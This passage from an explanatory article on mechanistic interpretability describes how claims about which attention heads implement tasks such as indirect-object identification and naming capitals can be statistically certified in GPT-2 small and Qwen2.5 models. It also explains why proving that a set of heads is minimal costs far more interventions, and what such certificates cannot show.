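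The team then tested seven instruction-tuned language models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on IOI, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot. Before collecting new data, they recorded each claim, its candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

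The success rate of 220 out of 223 shows that researchers can confirm well-specified claims of this kind in models with billions of parameters, and can usually predict how much work it will take. It doesn't mean that published circuit claims are usually true, because the team chose claims that the pilot had already suggested were true, with an estimated success rate at least slightly above the threshold.

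### Why minimality costs more

A researcher can show that a small set of heads is enough by finding one set that works, but she has to rule out every smaller set to show that it is the smallest possible.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study has 336 attention heads. For naming capitals, certifying that some set of three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time took 100 interventions. Certifying that no single head reaches 90% took 800, and ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148, or about two per pair. Two are usually enough because most pairs almost never work, and a pair that succeeded 90% of the time would have only a 1% chance of failing twice in a row. Ruling out all of the roughly 6.3 million sets of three at the same rate would take more than 12 million interventions.

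He and colleagues established the exact minimum number of heads required in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For naming capitals, the minimum was two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three models got at least 99.9% of the capitals right, so this difference could not be seen from their accuracy.

### Precise claims and vague ones

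Mahale's disagreements and the certificates of He and colleagues are compatible because the two studies tested different kinds of claim. "The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small" can refer to the 26 heads Wang's team found, the three heads that can switch the answer at the last token, or a set of 10 to 10,000 connections. Each comes from a different combination of components, ablation and success criterion. To certify a claim, a researcher must fix all three before testing it. A second analyst who uses the same definitions and prompt source is then very likely to agree about whether the rate exceeds the threshold.

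The certificate doesn't show that the definitions were good. Changing the donor prompts or the threshold produces a different claim, which may be false. At a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, GPT-2 small needs four heads for IOI, because its best set of three succeeds only 90.5% of the time. The certificate also doesn't show that the successful set is the only one.

A certified set of heads may merely carry an answer that the model computed earlier, by discarding repeated names or in some other way. To certify a particular rule, an analyst would have to swap the value of one of its variables in cases where rival rules predict different results.

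A certificate of a swap's success rate concerns an average over prompts from a particular source. The GPT-2 experiments used 12 sentence templates. If each template were equally common and a swap succeeded on every prompt from 11 of them but on none from the twelfth, its success rate would be 91.7%. A certificate could correctly confirm that the rate exceeds 90% even though the swap always fails on one kind of sentence.

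A researcher can test each template separately. If the true rate were 95% on all 12, showing that each exceeds 90% would take at least 12 × 180, or about 2,200, interventions. This would rule out the failure in the example, but not failures on a thirteenth template or rare failures within the first 12.

As with ordinary accuracy, no number of random prompts can show that a swap works on every input in a large scope. A mechanism that fails on one extremely rare input gives almost the same results as one that never fails, so *D*\* is zero for the claim that there are no failures. To establish that claim, a researcher has to check every input or prove it from the weights, as researchers have tried to do for average accuracy with the compact proofs for small networks.
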